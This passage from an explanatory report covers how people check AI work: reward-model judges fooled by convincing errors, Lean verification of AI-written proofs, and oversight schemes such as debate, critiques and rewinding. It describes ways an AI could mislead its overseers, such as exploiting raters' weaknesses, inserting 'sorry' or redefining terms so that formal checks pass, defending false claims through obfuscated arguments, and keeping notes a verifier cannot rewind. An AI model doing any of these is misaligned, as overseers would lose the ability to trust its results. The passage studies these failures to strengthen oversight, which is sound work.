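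A system that intended to deceive its judges could do more damage, because it could deliberately look for their weaknesses. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their formulas might not hold for systems capable of them.

### Would better raters or more time be enough?

The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had three minutes to check an argument about a long passage. Giving judges more time or hiring more skilled ones would probably work for these two tasks. People without time limits had produced the answer key for the reading questions and the tests for the programs, so careful people could evidently find the right answers. The models trained on correctness also show that a more accurate reward makes a model less misleading. The researchers didn't vary their judges' skill or time, so they can't say how much either would have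 helped.

But the researchers had screened their judges, trained them and paid them for accuracy, which left them better placed than many of the people whose ratings developers use, who may be anonymous, untrained and willing to spend only a minute on an answer. The judges still made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

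Giving more time to the people who supply the training data isn't enough on its own either. The first reading model in the table learned from people who worked without a time limit, but the false approval rate for its answers still rose by 24 points among people who later had three minutes to judge them.

Better raters also make errors that a system can exploit, though different ones. In the worked case, suppose experts replace the original judge and approve only 5% of wrong answers before training. Two-thirds of the answers they approve are then correct, up from one-third. But if training raises their false approval rate to about 25%, the share falls back to one-third, which cancels the benefit of hiring them. How far the rate rises depends on how many convincing errors the system can still find, and nobody can work that out from the experts' performance before training.

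Bowkis and colleagues consider ways to improve human judgement, including choosing and training judges more carefully, designing better interfaces and organising structured discussion among experts. They think these are "likely to be insufficient" for the hardest research tasks, because human judgement has limits that more care cannot remove. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is persuasive for tasks that experts get wrong even with plenty of time. Where experts would find the right answer if they took longer, improving human judgement is a sound remedy, and the main obstacle is cost.

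Developers who rely on human raters can at least measure the false approval rate again after training, using questions with known answers that they kept out of the training data. Reading a few of the model's answers is a poor substitute because, as Wen and colleagues point out, answers that fool raters may also fool developers. But the test works only on questions with known answers, and a system may be more misleading on unsettled questions.

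## What have AI-written proofs shown about claims few people can follow?

Mathematics offers people the best chance of checking an AI system's answer to an unsettled question. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of proofs of claims that mathematicians had failed to settle, and many of these proofs can be followed by only a few people.

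Mathematicians faced proofs they couldn't check long before AI wrote any. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for years and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Hales then turned to *formal proof*, which means writing an argument so precisely that a program can check every step. Formalising this proof took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines.

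AI has made formalisation much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days.

### What Lean checks

Claude's translation, like most of the year's formal proofs, was in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

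1. They state the theorem and make sure that every term in it has a definition. A whole number a is even if a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. They give the argument. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.
3. Lean's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The last equality, for example, relies on the distributive law, which is already a theorem in Mathlib.
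4. The distributive law has its own proof, which the kernel checks in the same way, and so on down to Lean's basic rules and *axioms*, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms. One of them lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty.

Lean code that runs without errors isn't always a complete proof. A programmer can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the rest while treating the gap as an extra axiom. An AI system could also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe Comparator, a program that guards against such tricks. It compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement, and accepts the submission only if it proves exactly that statement, defines every term in the same way and uses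 only the three standard axioms. Comparator also runs the whole proof through the kernel again. People then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

The kernel is also a program, and at least one bug in it could have let an invalid proof through. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

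### What people still have to check

None of these programs can check whether the theorem means what its author intended. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean must give a natural number, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that its payment system never overdraws an account. Someone writes the balance a and the payment b as natural numbers, and states the claim as

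a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b

Lean will accept a one-line proof that a customer's balance never falls below 0 if the balance is defined as a natural number, because no natural number is less than 0. But a customer who has £2 and pays £3 is £1 overdrawn. Every step of the proof is valid, and the mistake is using natural numbers for the balance. With integers, which include negative numbers, 2 − 3 would be −1 and the claim would be false, so nobody could have proved it.

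Some mistakes make a statement false, and therefore impossible to prove. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes it for all natural numbers has accidentally included 0, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. They will discover the mistake when every attempt at a proof fails.

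A mistake that makes a theorem too hard to prove therefore tends to be noticed, while one that makes it too easy may not be. But a mistake of the first kind can also go unnoticed when an AI system gets credit for either proving or disproving a statement. For example, the system could "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem by setting a variable to zero if the formal statement allowed it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark gives credit for either result, so Bloom reviewed every statement that an AI had translated for it.

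### Proofs that people had to read

The year's first prominent test, First Proof, involved proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It consisted of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and posted the model's attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

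This mistake shows that a company with expert mathematicians can approve a wrong proof, although one mistake is too few to estimate a false approval rate, and OpenAI called the exercise a fast sprint. Correcting the mistake was easier than it would be on an open problem, because the organisers already had a solution.

For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 submissions, two or three referees to each, without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Refereeing like this is probably about as good as unaided human checking gets, but people would have to repeat all the work for every new system.

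Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, described another difficulty in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. People who were bad at mathematics used to write it badly, so readers knew to be careful when the writing was clumsy. AI systems can write a wrong proof that looks just as professional as a right one. Tao thought that making AI systems produce formal proofs would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

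Readers can still check a short proof without Lean. On 20 May OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the 18-page result that became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians soon built on it, and by August OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers, including one arguing that another well-known conjecture is false for real numbers. Researchers who extend a result have to work with its details, so they have more chance of finding a mistake than someone who only reads it.

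An even easier case came on 19 July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said Claude had discovered it. The conjecture says that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. A counterexample is a certificate because a reader can check by calculation that the function is of the right kind and sends two different points to the same place.

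### When most attempts fail

On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten long-standing problems, including the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's model found the arguments and later formalised each one in Lean, while people helped prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model.

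OpenAI called the ten results a selection and didn't say how many other problems the model had tried. In a lecture earlier in the year, Tao had warned that companies announce AI's successes but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none.

Such a low success rate would be a serious problem for a human judge. If only 3% of a system's answers were correct, and the fairly good judge from the approval formula reviewed them, only 12% of the answers the judge approved would be correct. Lean avoids this problem because its false approval rate is zero as long as the kernel never accepts an invalid proof. This is the main reason to prefer a formal check to a human reader.

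### A correct theorem with a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a written proof that it can, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two versions don't match.

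They show how this can happen with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that used a wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT turned it into a valid Lean proof by using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

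An AI system that formalises a proof typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. It uses the written argument as a guide but is not penalised for taking a different route. If the argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

In OpenAI's case, one step limits how rapidly the solution of an equation can vary by bounding the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of the input. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code needs m + 5 because it adds up a different series. At another step, which limits the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different method.

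Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The discrepancies are therefore no reason to doubt the theorem, but they matter to mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the proof works, because the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof.

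The same paper argues that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully is even harder than deciding whether a program halts, which no computer can do for every program. But that result covers every possible text, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation. Bastounis and colleagues made such comparisons by hand, with some help from ChatGPT, and found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

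On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in a 79-page paper. The result depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Of the remaining 719 main results, OpenAI's repository listed 300, or about 42%, as formalised in Lean.

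None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI also amended several other papers. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a paper on a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it if he were a journal editor.

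Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not support its main claim. Buzzard looked at 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard saw no reason to expect that the other results would fail his tests. But by 12 November nobody had run those tests systematically, so having Lean code did not yet mean that a result had been checked.

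OpenAI said it drew on advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study. But *AI causes uproar in mathematics* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company didn't follow AGMAI's recommendations to name the model and publish the prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much people guided a proof.

### Is it the theorem that OpenAI announced?

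OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle around, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve problems like the dinner host's. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could examine it.

The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. It gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it while they checked the result.

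On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, although its members said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a statement dated 25 November, explains that a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question for the committee was whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof checker would have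 detected.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result still falls short of the existence half of the prize problem. The official description excludes what it calls weak existence unless other arguments establish the theory's properties. Weak existence means showing that a sequence of approximations has at least one limit, without identifying the limit or its properties. For example, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … alternates between 1 and 0, so a proof that some of its terms approach a limit doesn't establish whether that limit is 1 or 0.

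Woit and the committee could both be right, since the theorem may be a genuine construction of the theory without being the one the prize asks for. Their disagreement is about what the word "exists" should mean, so a million lines of verified code can't settle it.

Woit notes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that AGMAI had called for OpenAI to release the details immediately. The committee defended the delay because a check before release had caught shortcomings. But it accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it. On 25 November it released everything it still held, including the written proof, and marked each item as unassessed.

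### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that a function closely linked to the distribution of the prime numbers equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Reading the Lean at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work.

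The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof, based on four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
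- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The Yang–Mills proof was much shorter, but the committee needed about two weeks, and people still disagree about what the proof established. The difference seems to come mainly from when people agreed on the statements. Mathematicians had agreed on how to express the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone had a proof, while the physicists had to work out what a proof of Yang–Mills existence should show after OpenAI had produced one.

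Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

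### Correct but not understood

On an optimistic reading of these events, formal checking lets a few experts judge one statement instead of 17 million lines. The AI's skill at persuasion doesn't help it, since the experts can write the statement themselves. AI systems can then attempt proofs that no referee could check.

Even the statement and its definitions can be long, though. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure. Its crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence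 for them is that the proof succeeded. That is reasonable up to a point, because a wrong definition could easily leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad, like the bank's subtraction, might not prevent a proof.

A more pessimistic reading is that Lean certifies results nobody understands. Alpöge admitted that he had still to master the steps Claude contributed, and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Until recently, someone could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who was properly convinced also had an explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a proof checked in Lean can convince people without giving them an explanation.

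Buzzard is less troubled by this. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and that mathematics still functions. But every part of those papers has at least one person who understands it. When the communities certified the proof, nobody may have understood some of the steps that Claude supplied.

Tao worries about what happens after AI solves a problem. He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians explore but aren't the destination. He thinks the failed attempts and partial results along the way can be worth more than the solution. He has seen far fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations come out of the AI results than out of traditional breakthroughs. That may be partly because the AI results are so new. The unit distance result also shows that people can build on an AI's proof when they can read it.

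The optimistic reading seems right when the question is whether a theorem is true. A proof that has passed the four checks deserves more confidence than most published proofs, whether or not anyone understands it. Understanding matters for other decisions, such as whether the method would work on a similar problem. AI systems can also write explanations, and people were using AI agents to do so within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release. But readers must again judge for themselves whether a convincing explanation is correct. The Navier–Stokes paper showed that Lean can verify a theorem without verifying the accompanying explanation of why it is true.

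### Claims that Lean can't check

Formal checking needs a precise statement, and many important questions don't have one. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, argues that the Yang–Mills result shows what AI can do when the target is fixed and someone has written down the criteria (Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*). By contrast, physicists don't agree on what they would need to prove for a theory of quantum gravity. They would first have to choose the right physical principles, which a proof checker can't do for them.

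Even a precise statement may not settle a question about the world. The Navier–Stokes proofs show that the equations allow infinite speed. No real river will reach it, so the equations must stop describing water well at that point. Physicists trust Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements, and they trusted it before anyone had proved that it exists.

The central bank would face this problem if it asked an AI adviser for a formal proof that cutting interest rates will lower unemployment. The proof would have to start from assumptions about how firms and households behave, and Lean would check only that the conclusion follows from them. If the adviser also chose the assumptions, it could pick ones that make the conclusion easy to prove. Even if the economists were certain of every step, they would still have to judge for themselves whether the assumptions describe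 their economy.

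## How far can AI assistance extend human judgement?

The central bank's economists could ask a second AI system to look for weak assumptions in their adviser's argument. This might lead them to approve fewer bad policies, but nobody could measure the improvement, because nobody knows in advance which policies are bad.

Researchers get around this by testing assistance on questions that some people can already answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*, because the AI sits between non-experts and experts. Non-experts who would do badly alone work on a task with an AI that is more capable than they are but unreliable. Experts take no part until the end, when they mark the results. The closer the non-experts come to the experts' answers, the better the assistance.

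Bowman and colleagues tried this with a very basic form of assistance, letting people chat with a language model. The tasks were MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and the story questions with a five-minute limit. People with the model did substantially better than people alone, and better than the model alone. They must have caught some of its mistakes, since copying every answer would only have matched the model's score.

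A sandwiching test needs experts who know the answers, so it can't show that the same assistance would work on questions beyond every expert. Researchers can at least look for a trend by pairing the same supervisor with increasingly strong systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 with four games, including a wargame and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. Every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

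### Critiques and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a second model points out a specific mistake for the judge to check, like the bug reports in Leike's example. In studies by OpenAI researchers, such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in AI-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). According to Elasky and colleagues, the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that people will get better at finding flaws as models improve.

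When a critic finds no flaw in an answer, that is also some evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose half of a system's answers are wrong, and a critic finds a real flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 answers, 600 will survive, and 500 of those (83%) will be correct. But the critic's 80% detection rate has to be measured on answers that someone else has marked as right or wrong. The rate could also fall if developers train the system until its answers get past the critic.

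AI assistance that argues for an answer can make people worse at judging it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing errors.

Another approach is to split a question that people can't judge into smaller ones that they can. The economists may not know whether to cut interest rates, but they can check whether a study that the adviser cites really measured unemployment. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's 2018 paper built a training method on this idea, called *iterated amplification*:

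1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the hard question.
4. Developers train the AI to give that answer directly, then repeat the process with harder questions.

People can judge the answer to a hard question one step at a time, but small errors add up. If an argument has 100 steps and a judge is right about each step 99% of the time, the judge has only a 37% chance of getting through a valid argument without wrongly rejecting a step. Checking steps separately can also miss inconsistencies between them. For example, "inflation" might mean consumer prices in one step and wages in another, and two people who each see only one of those steps would both accept the step they see.

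In a 2020 experiment, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of a longer argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but Zhang and colleagues report that verdicts on individual steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Why debate could go further

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 so that a judge would need to check only one part of a long argument. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each tries to show the judge where the other is wrong.

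Suppose an AI claims that a shop's eight payments come to £110. The payments are £12, £7, £30, £5, £9, £14, £21 and £2, which add up to £100. A second AI disputes the total, so the first has to give a total for each half. It gives £54 for the first four payments, which is correct, and £56 for the last four, which is £10 too high. The second AI disputes the £56, so the first splits it into £33 for the first two of those payments and £23 for the other two. The second AI disputes the £33, and the first says that those two payments were £9 and £24. The second AI disputes the £24, and the judge looks at the receipt, which shows £14.

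The judge has added three pairs of numbers and read one receipt. With a million payments, the same procedure would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still read only one receipt. If a total is wrong, at least one of its two halves must be wrong, so an opponent who can add up the payments always has something to dispute. If the total is right, the first AI can defend it by giving correct figures.

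The theory shows that debate can settle much harder questions than sums. The dinner host in the earlier example could check a proposed guest list for 300 people because the list itself was a certificate. If the host and a rival instead take turns deciding whether each person comes, it is much harder to check whether the host can make the final list meet every condition, whatever the rival does. A certificate would have to give the host's reply to every possible sequence of the rival's 150 choices, and there are about 10^45 of those.

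In a debate, one AI makes the host's choices and the other makes the rival's. The judge then checks only the one guest list that results. If the host can always succeed, an AI that plays the host perfectly will win, and if not, one that plays the rival perfectly will win.

Questions of this kind belong to *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe that it includes much more. A judge who can settle questions in NP by checking a certificate from one AI can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two AIs debate it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) summarises this 2018 result as DEBATE = PSPACE.

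The result assumes that at least one AI argues for the correct answer well enough to win, and that the judge decides the last step correctly. A judge who can read receipts can use debate to check a million payments, but not if they favour whichever AI sounds more confident.

### Do people judge better after a debate?

Early debate experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judges saw only what the debaters told them about it. Debate helped, and people judged better than language models did. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks in such experiments when the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding relevant passages,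 which differs from helping a judge who has all the evidence but can't evaluate it.

Two later studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In both studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The judges chose between two options before and after hearing the AI.

| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
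|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which GPT-4o played all the advisers and had sources to cite.

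Their consultancy results show how persuasive a single adviser can be. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. In the approval formula, agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the consultant was right by only about 1.3. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, about half changed their minds.

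Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The sceptics improved after both, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, so that fewer people would have strong opinions. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

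The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, and the debate percentages in the table fit a group of 92, which gives the final accuracy of 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges had started below 50%, probably because the false statements were written to sound plausible. A method that only made them forget their first impression and guess would also have raised their accuracy, by about nine points.

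Among participants who judged a debate alone or would later discuss it in a group, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. Combining several people's votes gave the most accurate results. Groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it when confident people's votes counted for more, and 43.1% and 62.5% when all votes counted equally. Discussing the debate with other people made almost no difference.

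Both studies make debate look somewhat better than it would be in practice. One of the two options was always correct, so a judge who rejected the worse argument ended up with the right answer. If two AI advisers recommended different bad policies to the central bank, the economists could judge the debate perfectly and still pick a bad policy. The consultants were also at a disadvantage because they had to defend answers they might never have given. These results are good evidence that hearing both sides is safer than hearing one, but weaker evidence that debate makes people reliable.

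### When AI judges benefit

Training can require millions of judgements, so developers would probably use AI judges for most debates. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges on the same questions, and most did not improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little to gain because they already had most of the facts, but that doesn't explain why Gemma changed so many right answers to wrong ones.

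Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers a program could check. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the version without a critic, the first model defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for a claim it had assessed as false.

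The table shows how the judge's score changed when the researchers added the critic. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. The last column shows the share of a sample of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
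|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticism as something to check. The false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges did not reject noticeably more correct solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism.

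Almost all the improvement came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a single independent critique was nearly as good as a full debate and used fewer resources.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the two conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic, if some questions have known answers. They also suggest that debate may disappoint on the hardest questions, because a judge who can't check a criticism has to trust the critic.

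### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

In the shop example, the second AI could always find the wrong half by adding up the payments. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano realised in 2020 that an honest debater may not be able to do this. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their team's earlier work at OpenAI on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators didn't know. It then describes this difficulty, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

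In a debate between two AIs, the first might claim that a 2,000-digit product of two primes has no factors apart from 1 and itself. Both AIs can know that this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The first AI then splits its claim into two statements, that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that there is none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but the second AI can't tell which, because nobody can factorise the number.

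The second AI can only guess which half to dispute, and it would have to guess correctly about 3,300 times in a row to reach the factor. If it guesses wrong once, the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide the original one. The judge confirms this, and the AI defending the false claim wins the debate.

In this case the second AI could tell the judge about the quick test. In a debate about economic policy, it might know from many similar cases that the conclusion is wrong but have no such test to offer. The judge can't simply distrust arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, because a dishonest AI could claim that any long, valid argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

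*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around this problem. The first AI, the *prover*, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The second, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to say which one is false. The prover can dispute a probability as too high or too low.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong, but neither AI can identify which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that some of these estimates are too low, which it can't do unless it can locate the flaw better than the estimator can.

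The guarantee is that an honest AI can win with about as much computation as its opponent. It depends on a *stability* assumption, roughly that the truth of a claim must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A valid argument with 100 indispensable steps would fail this test if the estimator could reasonably be only 99% sure of each. An honest prover would have to find an argument for the same conclusion that is less sensitive to such changes, and there may not be one. The guarantee also requires the human judge to answer the small questions at the end correctly.

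### Checking one AI without an honest opponent

Debate is little use if neither AI can be trusted to argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues avoid the need for an honest opponent by resetting the AI between questions, which can't be done to a person. They save the AI's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask it something else. The AI can't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

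One example is an AI that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. Suppose that its verdict combines a million small judgements, each of which a person could make, and would stay the same even if 1% of them were wrong. The AI must then get more than 10,000 judgements wrong to reach a false verdict, so a person who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rewinding stops the AI from changing its other answers once it knows which ones the person has asked about.

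In a small experiment, an image classifier replaced the person. For computations with up to 67 million of the classifier's judgements, the verifier typically needed to check only about 76. Guan and colleagues warn that the method fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

The verdict also must not depend on just a few of the small judgements. If a single forged signature makes the company guilty, checking 300 of a million judgements will almost certainly miss it. And someone has to write out exactly how the small judgements combine into a verdict, which is hard to imagine for the central bank's decision.

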